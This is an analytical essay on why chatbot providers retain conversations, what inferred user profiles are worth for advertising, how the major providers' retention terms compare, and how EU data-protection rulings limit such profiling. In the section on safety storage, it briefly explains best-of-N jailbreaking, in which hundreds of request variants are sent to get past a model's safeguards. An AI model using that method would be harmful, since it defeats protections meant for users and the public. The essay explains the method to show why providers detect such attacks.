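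The models in these experiments were also weaker than those providers have now. Zaman and Garimella compared four before choosing one. The smallest (8 billion parameters) guessed age with 38% accuracy, and the largest (70 billion) with 51%. A provider can use a far stronger model on the complete log, including the files and statements that the researchers removed. No outsider has measured how accurate its guesses would be.

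## What inferred attributes are worth to a provider

Knowing something about Ana earns a provider money only if it changes which ad she sees or what an advertiser pays for it. For one user over one year, the gain from keeping her data is:

gain = (extra revenue per ad × ads shown) − storage − legal risk − breach risk − lost users

The extra revenue per ad is what an ad earns with the user's profile, minus what the same space would earn using only the current chat. Legal risk is the chance of a fine or lawsuit multiplied by its cost, and breach risk is calculated the same way for a leak. Lost users is the revenue lost when people leave because they object to being profiled. Outsiders can only guess at most of these costs, but economists have measured the extra revenue per ad on ordinary websites many times, with very different results.

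### What happened when websites lost their data

Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, studied a European privacy directive that made it harder for advertisers to follow people from site to site. Five countries put the directive into force between December 2003 and June 2004. A market research firm was already testing banner ads by showing each one to a random part of its target audience and showing the rest a placebo ad, usually for a nonprofit. The firm then asked both groups how likely they were to buy the product, and collected 3.3 million answers about 9,596 campaigns in ten countries.

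Before the laws, 40.7% of Europeans who saw an ad said they were likely to buy the product, compared with 37.7% of those who didn't, so the ads raised purchase intentions by 3 percentage points. Afterwards they raised them by only 0.2 points, while the effect outside Europe barely changed. Once they adjusted for differences between campaigns, Goldfarb and Tucker estimated that European ads lost about 65% of their effect. Europeans responded to ads on foreign websites as before, while foreigners responded less to ads on European websites, so the drop probably wasn't caused by Europeans tiring of banner ads.

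The most useful result for chatbots is that ads on specialized websites, such as those about travel or babies, lost much less than ads on general ones, such as news sites. Somebody reading about strollers has already shown what she might buy. Ana's question about van sizes does the same, but her request for a birthday poem reveals little about what she might buy, so stored data should matter mostly for the poem.

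The 65% figure is uncertain, because the standard error in the main result allows for anything from a loss of about 12% to a loss of the whole effect. The figure is also based on whether people said they would buy something, and people often don't follow through.

In a 2020 study, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du looked at prices instead. Many American ads carry an icon, AdChoices, that people can click to opt out of targeting based on their browsing. On an ad exchange, ads shown to people who had opted out earned 52% less than comparable ads shown to everyone else. The researchers estimated the loss at no more than about $8.58 per person who opted out, and these people accounted for only 0.23% of American ad views.

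People who opt out may differ from those who don't, but random assignment avoids this problem. In 2019 Google disabled cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognize a browser, for a random share of visitors to 500 large publishers. Revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average. Google had an interest in showing that cookies were valuable, but the experiment was well designed.

Also in 2019, Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied millions of ad sales on one large American media company's websites and got a very different answer. They compared visitors with and without a cookie, adjusting for differences such as device and location. The cookie raised the publisher's revenue by about 4%, or $0.00008 per ad.

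Another test came in April 2021, when Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta said the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, roughly 8% of the revenue it would otherwise have had. That figure may be too high, because Meta was in a public fight with Apple at the time and had other troubles to explain to investors.

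Nils Wernerfelt and three colleagues isolated the effect better, using Meta's data on more than 70,000 advertisers. They compared ads aimed at people likely to buy, which require purchase reports from advertisers' websites, with ads aimed at people likely to click, which don't. They estimated that losing the purchase reports would raise the median cost of winning a customer from $43.88 to $60.19.

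Some of these results measure the loss from removing a profile and others measure the gain from adding one, so they need converting before they can be compared. If an ad earns $1.00 with a profile and $0.48 without one, removing the profile cuts revenue by 52%, while adding it raises revenue by 108%.

| Study | What disappeared | Reported result | What the data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, Shriver and Du | Browsing profiles of people who opted out | 52% less revenue | 108% |
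| Google's experiment | Cookies of random visitors | 52% less revenue | 108% |
| Wernerfelt and colleagues | Purchase reports from other websites | 37% higher cost per customer | 37% |
| Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti | Cookies of some visitors | 4% gain with a cookie | 4% |

### Why the estimates differ so widely

Part of the gap comes from whose income the researchers counted. Marotta and her colleagues measured publishers' revenue after exchanges and other middlemen had taken their share. In *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) found few studies of how much of the benefit these middlemen keep, but they note that Google's parent company and Meta have operating margins of roughly 25%, compared with about 11% for the advertising industry. OpenAI owns both the ad space and the profile, so it can keep more of the gain than a newspaper can,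 and 4% may be too low an estimate for it.

On the other hand, 108% is probably too high. An advertiser that loses a cookie also can't tell how many times somebody has seen its ad or whether she bought anything afterwards. OpenAI can count ads and match purchases for a logged-in user without storing any guesses about her interests. It also has the current chat, which usually gives it more information for choosing an ad than a news article gives a publisher.

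How far ad prices fall without profiles also depends on how many people lack one. When 0.23% of ad views come without a profile, advertisers can easily spend their money on the rest. If nobody had a profile, advertisers would still have to spend much of that money somewhere, so prices would fall less. A provider that gave up profiles while Google and Meta kept theirs would be in roughly the same position as the opted-out user, because advertisers could spend their budgets elsewhere.

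Profiles can also raise ad prices by bringing in more bidders. In Moradi and colleagues' example, a seller of golf equipment used to advertise in golf magazines, where it competed with other golf sellers. With tracking, sellers of sports cars, Italian shoes and cooking classes can bid to reach the same golfer. Since the runner-up's bid sets the price, a shoe shop that comes second can increase the provider's revenue even though its ad isn't shown.

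The largest figures in this debate do not measure the income of the company that holds the profiles. Implement Consulting Group's *Economic value of Personalized digital ads in the EU*, which argues against new rules, credits personalized ads with a €25 billion contribution to GDP and with €100 billion of revenue in 2023. Moradi and colleagues also caution that studies of merchants often count sales that moved from one shop to another.

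### A worked example

Suppose a free user sees 50 ads a year, at the $60 per thousand views that OpenAI reportedly charged at launch. Without a profile, she brings in $3.00, from 20 ads beside chats about buying something at 12 cents each and 30 other ads at 2 cents each. Suppose also that a profile raises the value of the ads in shopping chats by 5%, which adds 12 cents in total, and doubles the value of the rest, which adds 60 cents. The provider then earns 72 cents more from her a year, an increase of 24%.

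In this example, five sixths of the gain from keeping profiles comes from chats unrelated to shopping, although those chats bring in only a fifth of the revenue when the provider keeps no profiles. A provider that showed ads only in shopping chats would give up little by promising not to keep profiles.

For the costs, suppose that storage takes 2 cents a year. There is a 2% chance each year of a legal penalty costing $5 per user, and a 1% chance of a breach costing $10 per user, so each risk costs 10 cents. Finally, 3% of users leave over the profiling and take their ad revenue with them. The table compares the 24% case with the lowest and highest estimates from the web:

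| Per user per year | Profile adds 4% | Profile adds 24% | Profile adds 108% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ad revenue | $0.12 | $0.72 | $3.25 |
| Storage | −$0.02 | −$0.02 | −$0.02 |
| Legal risk | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Breach risk | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Lost users | −$0.09 | −$0.11 | −$0.19 |
| Gain from keeping the profile | −$0.19 | $0.39 | $2.84 |

Only the $60, 4% and 108% figures come from outside the example. The rest are assumptions, including that $60 is a fair price for an ad chosen without a profile. With these numbers, keeping the profile pays if it adds more than about 11% to ad revenue.

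That threshold falls as the advertising business grows. If the same user brought in $55 a year without a profile, which is close to what Meta earns per user, the profile would only have to add about 3.5%. Profiling would be barely profitable even at the lowest estimate from the web. If the profile added 24%, it would earn nearly $11 per user, or $11 billion a year from a billion users. Fines might grow with revenue too, but the commitment problem would remain, because a promise not to profile users that costs a provider almost nothing in its first year of advertising could become very expensive to keep.

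The example also leaves out how quickly data lose value. Knowing about Ana's move is worth a lot to a moving company in February and nothing in April. Her income and child's age stay useful longer, but advertisers can often get those from other companies. A provider might therefore get most of the advertising value by keeping chats for a few months.

Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker similarly found little evidence that the accuracy of search results changed when Yahoo and Bing altered how long they stored people's searches. Their study looked at search results, so it is only weak evidence about ads.

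### What ChatGPT, Google and Meta earn per user

ChatGPT's annualized advertising run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to twelve months, rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion at the end of August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach*. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said it had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the last figure may be a peak.

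OpenAI said in April that it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. Adding up the run rates month by month gives about $0.9 billion for the whole year. The business is growing quickly, but it has probably missed that forecast by a wide margin.

Dividing by the number of users puts ChatGPT far behind the established companies:

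| Service | Ad revenue per year | Users | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, end of August 2026 | $1 billion (run rate) | Over 1 billion weekly | Under $1 |
| ChatGPT, after Cyber Monday 2026 | $3 billion (run rate) | About 1.2 billion weekly | $2.50 |
| Meta, 2025 | About $195 billion | About 3.6 billion daily | $54 |
| Google | $265 billion | 4 billion (assumed) | $66 |

Google's revenue is the figure Goldman gave in January. Google doesn't publish a single count of its users, so the $66 is rough. The ChatGPT rows understate what ads can earn, because they count subscribers and people in countries where ads had barely begun. If a third of ChatGPT's users saw ads, the $2.50 would become $7.50 per user who saw them.

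Low revenue per user is also normal at this stage. Facebook earned about $4 per user in 2010, the first year its revenue passed $1 billion. When OpenAI announced its first billion, Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thought the comparison with Google's early years held only loosely. One difference is that OpenAI already had about a billion users when it started selling ads.

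Advertisers haven't yet agreed on what a ChatGPT ad is worth. Some agencies complained in late August that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI described an online shop that had made $3 in sales for every dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. OpenAI chose this example, so we can't infer much about the average return from it, and even this shop may have lost money on the ads. If it kept 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it got back 90 cents for each dollar of advertising, or less if some customers would have bought anyway.

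The $60 launch price and the $3 to $5 per click that OpenAI later recommended are only starting points, and there is no public average of what advertisers pay now. At $60 per thousand views, a run rate of $3 billion would mean about 42 ads per weekly user per year, or fewer than one a week. At $20, it would be 125, or between two and three a week. Either way, ChatGPT shows very few ads compared with a social media feed. OpenAI could double its ad revenue by showing twice as many, which might annoy users but would require no profiles, whereas a profile adds only 24% in the example above.

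Google's experience suggests that good profiles aren't enough to make a conversation lucrative. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks on Google's ordinary search ads rose 8% from a year earlier in the third quarter and the average price per click rose 4%, which together make about 12% more revenue. But growth in search revenue slowed for a second quarter in a row, and Google gave lower earnings from its conversational AI Mode as one reason, according to *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026).

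Few companies know more about their users than Google, and it can use what it knows in both ordinary search and AI Mode. AI Mode's lower revenue must therefore come mainly from something else, such as fewer ads on the page or fewer clicks. Profiles may still be useful in AI Mode, which might earn even less without them.

Google and Meta earn similar amounts per user, even though Google built its business mainly on what people were searching for at that moment and Meta mainly on what it knew about them. A chatbot provider can use both methods, but the current chat alone may be enough to support a very large business.

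### Training and memory

Providers can also keep chats to improve their assistants, and at the moment this may be a stronger reason than advertising. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Even the Cyber Monday figure for ads is only 6% of that, and most of the rest depends on people and businesses paying for a good assistant.

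Chats are hard to price as training data because providers don't sell them. Licensing deals for other text offer a rough guide. In 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, or about 82 cents a year for each of Reddit's roughly 73 million daily users. Private chats could be worth more, since a provider can use them to see where its own model failed, and its rivals can't buy them. They could also be worth less, because the provider's model wrote half of each chat log, whereas people wrote Reddit's posts for one another.

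The value of one more user's chats also falls quickly as a provider collects more. A provider with ten million conversations about household budgets learns little from Ana's, so it can let her opt out of training and lose almost nothing, as long as most people don't do the same.

Memory could be worth much more per person. If each subscriber brings in $10 a month beyond the cost of serving her, and 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and is worth $200. If memory cuts monthly cancellations to 4.5%, she stays for about 22 months and is worth $222. The extra $22 comes to about $12 for each year she stays, roughly four times the largest gain in the advertising table. The half-point drop is an assumption, but a provider could measure the real one by delaying memory for a random group of new subscribers.

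A provider doesn't need every attribute it infers about Ana to keep her subscribed. If that were its only goal, it would have little reason to store the guess that she will soon need credit, but a lender would pay to reach people who are likely to need credit soon.

The different uses share costs, however. A provider that keeps chats for memory or training has already accepted the cost of storing them and most of the risk of a breach. In the worked example, removing those two costs lowers the break-even point for an advertising profile from about 11% of ad revenue to 6.5%. A company can therefore have good reasons to keep chats that are unrelated to advertising, then find that using them for ads costs very little more. OpenAI may soon be tempted to do so, because according to Ammon News its total revenue barely grew in October and November, while its ad income was rising fast.

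## What providers keep, for how long and for what purpose

Reusing stored chats for ads costs a provider little, so its retention periods matter even if it shows no ads today. The published periods for ordinary users range from 72 hours, for a temporary chat with Gemini, to no limit.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promise

These are the 2026 terms for personal accounts, mostly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, with a last row on business customers:

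| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a saved chat lasts | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Until the user deletes it |
| What remains after deletion | The chat, for up to 30 days | Chats that a human reviewer has read, for up to three years | The chat, for up to 30 days |
| Training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user allows it |
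| Training copies | Can outlast deletion once unlinked from the account | Reviewed chats last up to three years | Last up to five years, unlinked from the user |
| Choosing ads | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | No | No |
| Business customers | No training by default | Administrators choose 3, 18 or 36 months | No training without permission |

"Until the user deletes it" will often mean forever, because few people delete old chats. Google deletes them automatically after 18 months. If Ana asked Gemini about her rash in December 2026, the chat would disappear in June 2028. She can shorten this to 72 hours by turning off Keep Activity, but Gemini then loses its connection to her Gmail and documents.

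People may also read the chats. OpenAI allows authorized staff and contractors to read them to investigate abuse, help a user, handle a legal matter, or improve its models, though users can opt out of the last use. Google's reviewers check a sample of chats for bad answers and suggest better ones. Both companies warn users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

### What the Stanford study found

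In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues compared the privacy terms of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers read 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They considered language models unreliable for sorting the passages, so they did it by hand, using categories based largely on California's privacy law, and had a second person check each reader's work.

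They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Meta said it kept data for "as long as we need it to provide our Products", which sets no fixed period. Microsoft was the only one to describe removing names, phone numbers and sensitive data from chats before training on them. It also excluded the contents of uploaded files.

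The evidence on Amazon is weaker than the headline suggests. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside the chatbot, and their table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". The study also covers only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. Working out what they wrote took some effort, since OpenAI alone spread its terms over at least six documents.

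Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Meta has since widened Instagram's policy to also cover what other people tell Meta's assistant about a user. If Ana's brother asked Meta AI how to help a sister who is short of money, Meta could collect that as information about Ana. Microsoft may have made a similar change. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated service that tracks policy changes, summarized a revised Microsoft statement as letting the company personalize its Copilot assistant with data from its Bing search engine, Edge browser and MSN news site.

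### What deleting a chat leaves behind

Suppose Ana moves to Denver and deletes her ChatGPT conversation about it on April 1. The chat vanishes from her history immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion by May 1. Some of what came out of the conversation may survive:

| What OpenAI may hold | Does deleting the chat remove it? |
|---|---|
| The stored chat | Yes, within 30 days, unless OpenAI needs it for security or legal reasons |
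| The lease she uploaded, if ChatGPT saved it to her library | No, she has to delete the file too |
| A saved memory that she is moving to Denver | No, she has to delete the memory too |
| Ad topics, if she clicked on an ad for movers | Apparently not, since OpenAI provides a separate control for clearing them |
| A copy already unlinked from her account for training | No |
| A model trained on the chat | No |

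OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want ChatGPT to forget a fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the fact. The memory remains if they delete only the chat, and ChatGPT may still draw on the chat if they delete only the memory. Users can also select "Don't mention this again", but this only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted memory for another 30 days.

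She may also have trouble finding everything that needs deleting. ChatGPT can show her a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details that still affect replies.

Backups can add a further delay. OpenAI's backups of library files in business accounts may last up to 30 days after the files become inactive.

Google's rule for reviewed chats shows why users can't delete some copies of their chats. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, so that the reviewers don't know whose it is. Google then can't easily find that copy if the user asks to delete it. It may keep the copy for three years, twice as long as it keeps an unreviewed chat by default.

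The text of a chat may identify its author even without an account name, as with AOL's searches. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider report in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from chat data the contractors had shared with them.

Deleting a chat has no practical effect on a model already trained on it. During training, each chat slightly changes many of the model's parameters, and engineers can't look up the changes that came from Ana's chat and reverse them. Reliably removing its influence would mean retraining the model without it, which no company would do for one user. Anthropic tells users that withdrawing permission stops future training but doesn't affect finished models or training runs already in progress.

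A model can sometimes repeat text from its training data, most often text that appeared there many times, so training on conversations isn't always harmless. But one conversation about Denver among many millions barely changes a model, and it doesn't give the provider a record about Ana that it can look up. The memory and the ad topics matter far more for advertising, though they are smaller and simpler.

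Users can also import their chats into another assistant, which creates a copy that the first provider can't delete. Gemini lets people import memories and chats from other assistants, and Google treats the imported material like any other Gemini activity, including for training. Leaving ChatGPT is therefore easier than critics assume in their argument about broken promises, but Ana would have to delete her old chats from both services.

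### How the policies treat inferred attributes

Privacy policies describe what users type in more detail than what the provider infers from it. The clearest sentence on inference is in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026): "We don't process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you." According to the change log in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*, OpenAI added that sentence in early May 2026, about three months after it began showing ads.

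If OpenAI does what it says, it won't use Ana's description of her rash to infer that she has a chronic illness. But its statement covers only sensitive data, so OpenAI could still infer from her questions about schools and budgets that she has a child or will soon need credit. The statement also depends on OpenAI's purpose, so ChatGPT can still save the rash as a memory to give her better answers.

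Providers use friendlier names for other inferred attributes. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists "ads history and interests" among the data it collects from people on the Free and Go plans. Google's notice mentions "personalized insights", which Gemini generates from past chats when its memory feature is on. Google also says Gemini may use sensitive information from those chats to personalize its replies.

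Providers rarely give specific retention periods for what they infer from conversations. OpenAI does give one for what ChatGPT has learned from a user's chat history. If the user turns off the feature that draws on that history, OpenAI schedules the learned information for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats themselves.

Anthropic may keep a different kind of conclusion for much longer, even after deleting the chat it came from. When its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, it may keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. It uses these scores for safety, not advertising. Suppose the systems wrongly flag a novelist's question about poisons in December 2026. Anthropic could delete the text by December 2028 but keep the score until December 2033. During those five years, nobody could reread the question to see that the flag was a mistake.

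### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic announced that all Free, Pro and Max users would have to choose whether to allow training. It would keep the chats of users who agreed for five years, while the existing 30-day period would still apply to everyone else. Anthropic postponed the deadline from September 28 to October 8, after which users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

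Anthropic presented this as giving users control. King and colleagues classify it as a move to training by default, because training goes ahead unless the user opts out. The distinction matters because most people leave default settings alone. But Anthropic did show every existing user the choice instead of changing the default quietly.

The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed. This largely avoids the problem that Hitzig saw in ChatGPT's older chats, though someone who adds a question to an old chat may not realize that the new terms then cover the whole conversation.

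Anthropic also cut the time it keeps feedback, such as a chat that a user rated with a thumbs-down, to five years. It had previously kept feedback for ten years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?*

Anthropic said it was keeping chats longer to develop better models and detect abuse better. It excluded business customers from the change. The company had no advertising business in 2025 and promised four months later not to start one, so its five-year retention period is the best evidence that a provider can want to keep chats for years without wanting to sell ads.

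### The court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that some users were angry to learn that OpenAI still had chats they thought were gone.

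OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users. It said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it stored the preserved chats separately, that only a small legal and security team could open them, and that it could use them only to meet legal obligations. The order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and education customers, and developers with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's replies.

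OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, after a little over four months. In October it still held a limited set of chats from April to September because the Times continued to demand them, but it had not handed them over. The set probably starts in April because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to delete a chat, so some chats deleted in April were still on its servers when the order arrived in May.

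A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have expected it to be gone by July, but OpenAI might still have had it in October. OpenAI hadn't lied, because its terms already made an exception for legal obligations, but few users would have guessed that the exception could cover almost everyone at once.

The case also gives providers a business reason to store less. A court can't order a company to preserve or produce data it never recorded. Simon Willison, a software engineer quoted by VentureBeat, thought paying customers might switch to providers whose retention policies a court order couldn't undermine.

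### How much storage safety requires

Providers can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. If each version has a 0.5% chance of working, 400 attempts give the attacker about an 87% chance of at least one success. To recognize these attempts, most of which fail, as a single attack, a provider has to keep the requests for a while instead of discarding each one after checking it.

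Anthropic used this argument to impose new terms on business customers. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), it began on June 9 to keep all prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days, even for companies that had previously paid for a service that stored nothing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. A company that wanted the data for commercial reasons would probably have started with customers who were less able to leave.

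Many banks, hospitals and law firms found the rule hard to accept. After talking to more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a different system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers will be able to keep the logs in cloud storage they control, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software will scan the logs for signs of serious misuse and send any warning to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the newest generally available model with no retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

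OpenAI began testing something similar in August. Its system looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or the replies. Neither arrangement applies to personal accounts.

The obvious explanation is that a bank, unlike Ana, can negotiate, but there is also a technical reason. A bank mostly worries about a thief using its account or an employee abusing it, so it makes sense to give the bank the logs and the warnings. If the owner of a personal account is planning an attack, warning them would be useless, and letting them control the logs would be worse. OpenAI's safety signal might work for personal accounts because it goes to the provider.

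Safety is therefore a good reason to keep ordinary chats for about a month and flagged ones for longer, but only a weak reason to keep every harmless chat for years.

### Whether advertising explains long retention

Advertising doesn't seem to be the main reason providers keep chats, because OpenAI doesn't keep them longer for people who see ads. Its Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, but it keeps their chats until they delete them, as it does for free users. Business customers have the same default, although the owner of an Enterprise account can set a limit of 90 days or more. Google's default is 18 months for both consumers and business users.

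The timing doesn't fit an advertising motive either. King and colleagues recorded indefinite retention at OpenAI in May 2025, nine months before OpenAI ran its first ads. Google used to keep people's searches indefinitely and switched to a default of 18 months in 2020, when it already had a very large advertising business. It evidently didn't think it needed a permanent record of everyone's searches to sell ads.

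Providers also keep visible chats because people want to find them again and because the assistant can use them. OpenAI warns business customers that a short retention period limits how many past chats ChatGPT can refer to. Memory and chat history probably explain most of the "until you delete it" rules, while training explains why unlinked copies last for years. Legal duties explain particular exceptions, such as payment records and the chats in the Times case, but not why keeping everything is the default.

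These comparisons can't rule out that a company keeps chats partly because it might sell ads later. In the worked example on the value of profiles, storage and the risk of a breach cost 12 cents per user per year, and an advertising profile earned a net 39 cents. A provider without ads would gain from keeping chats for another year if it thought there was about a one-in-three chance that it would start selling ads the following year and use the chats for them. Only a company's internal documents could show whether it had made this calculation.

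There are too few large providers to separate the effect of advertising on retention from the effects of their other differences. Anthropic has no ads and sets a five-year retention period for training data, while Meta has a large advertising business and sets no clear limit. The companies differ more clearly in what they do with chats than in how long they keep them. Advertising has led OpenAI to collect data it had no use for before, such as which ads people hide and what they buy from advertisers.

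It has also changed what OpenAI may do with chats it was already keeping. TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT data automatically trains its AI models* reported an earlier assurance that OpenAI used chats to improve its models and not to build individual profiles for advertising. OpenAI can now use past chats to help choose ads and doesn't say how far back it looks, so Ana's chats from 2024 could be included unless she turns that use off or deletes them.

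## What European data-protection law permits

A provider that wants to use years of old chats to choose ads faces strict limits in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers any company that offers services to people in the European Union, wherever it is based. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply it, and Britain has kept a close copy. The Regulation contains little about inferred attributes, so the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has answered many of the questions about them in cases involving an exam paper, a declaration of interests and Facebook.

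Suppose Clara, who lives in Lyon, asks a chatbot whether raw-milk cheese is safe, what helps with morning nausea, and how long parental leave lasts. She never says that she is pregnant, and she may be asking for her sister. The provider's software estimates an 80% chance that she is pregnant and saves "probably pregnant" to her profile, a guess that advertisers would pay well for.

### Whether the guess is health data

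The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes the label "probably pregnant", even if the provider considers it its own opinion and not information about Clara. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because opinions count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. All three link the label to Clara, because it describes her, the provider uses it to choose her ads, and it changes what she sees.

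Health data are special category data, which a company may not process unless one of ten exceptions applies. Clara stated nothing about her health, but in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information the same protection as data that state it. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required people who received public funds to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* notes that these included details of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". Naming a partner usually discloses a person's sexual orientation. Under the ruling, a company needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of the exceptions to process such data, according to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special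 Category Data"*, a law firm's summary.

A partner's name is much stronger evidence than a question about cheese, but the Court does not require certainty. In October 2024 it ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines, which a German pharmacy sold through Amazon, were health data even though customers might be buying for someone else (C-21/23). A certain degree of probability was enough. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a 2023 judgment about Facebook, the Court had already held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The provider therefore can't avoid the rule by arguing that Clara may have been asking for a pregnant sister.

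Taken literally, these rulings make much ordinary data sensitive, since a grocery order can hint at a religion or an illness. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, instead considers how certain the inference is and whether the company draws it deliberately. Under that narrower test, the saved label would be sensitive even though the question about cheese might not be.

The Facebook judgment also holds that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rule. Most chat archives probably contain one. Karnam and colleagues found that about 10% of conversations contained health data. If each of Clara's conversations had that chance, thirty of them would have a 96% chance of including at least one with health data. The real figure is lower, because some people ask about their health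 much more often than others.

### Which legal basis could support ads

Every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, and three of them could plausibly cover advertising: the use is necessary for a contract with the user, the company has a legitimate interest that the user's own interests don't override, or the user consents.

From 2018, Meta argued that personalized ads were part of its contract with users. Campaigners complained on the day the GDPR took effect, but the Irish regulator didn't fine Meta until January 2023. It fined the company €390 million, roughly a third of 1% of its revenue the year before. Meta then switched to claiming a legitimate interest, and the EU's Court of Justice rejected both arguments that July in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*.

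The case began when Germany's competition authority barred Facebook from combining users' accounts with data from other websites and apps without their consent. The Court held that a contract can justify only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and a social network can work without personalized ads. On legitimate interest, it held that users can't reasonably expect a network to personalize ads without their consent, even if the network is free.

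A chatbot provider would therefore need Clara's consent to use her profile to choose ads, and the consent would have to be explicit because the profile contains health data. Agreeing to "more relevant ads" probably wouldn't be enough unless the request made clear that it covered guesses about her health. The provider would have to tell her in advance that it might conclude from her chats that she is pregnant. Monteiro and colleagues found that people were least comfortable with intrusive conclusions they hadn't expected, so a request that spelled this out might put many people off.

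One exception allows a company to use sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public". In the Facebook case, the Court held that visiting a website about a sensitive subject doesn't meet this condition. A private chat is even further from meeting it.

### How long the guess may last

Even when users consent, the law limits which data a provider may use and for how long. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta after seeing ads aimed at gay men, although he hadn't stated his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, the Court held that a social network may not target ads using all the personal data it has collected, without limits on time or type. This follows from data minimization, the principle that a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a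 public event, but the Court held that this didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for ads.

The Court did not specify a number of months, but in Clara's case the purpose suggests one. If the provider saves the label in January, when she is two months pregnant, it will be out of date by the end of August. A second principle, accuracy, then also requires the provider to correct or delete it. But the provider could replace it with "has a newborn" and later with "has a toddler", each time with a new reason for keeping the label. A limit on the age of the underlying chats would prevent this, unlike a limit on each label.

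The ruling poses a difficulty for any provider whose assistant can use past chats of any age to target ads. Its implications for other uses are less clear. *Training AI* (Griset, 2024), a question from a member of the European Parliament to the European Commission, apparently cited the judgment against Microsoft after press reports that the company trained models on customers' Word and Excel files. Microsoft denied the reports. The Court was ruling on advertising, and a provider could argue that training a model needs a wider range of data than choosing an ad.

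### Whether Clara can see, correct or erase it

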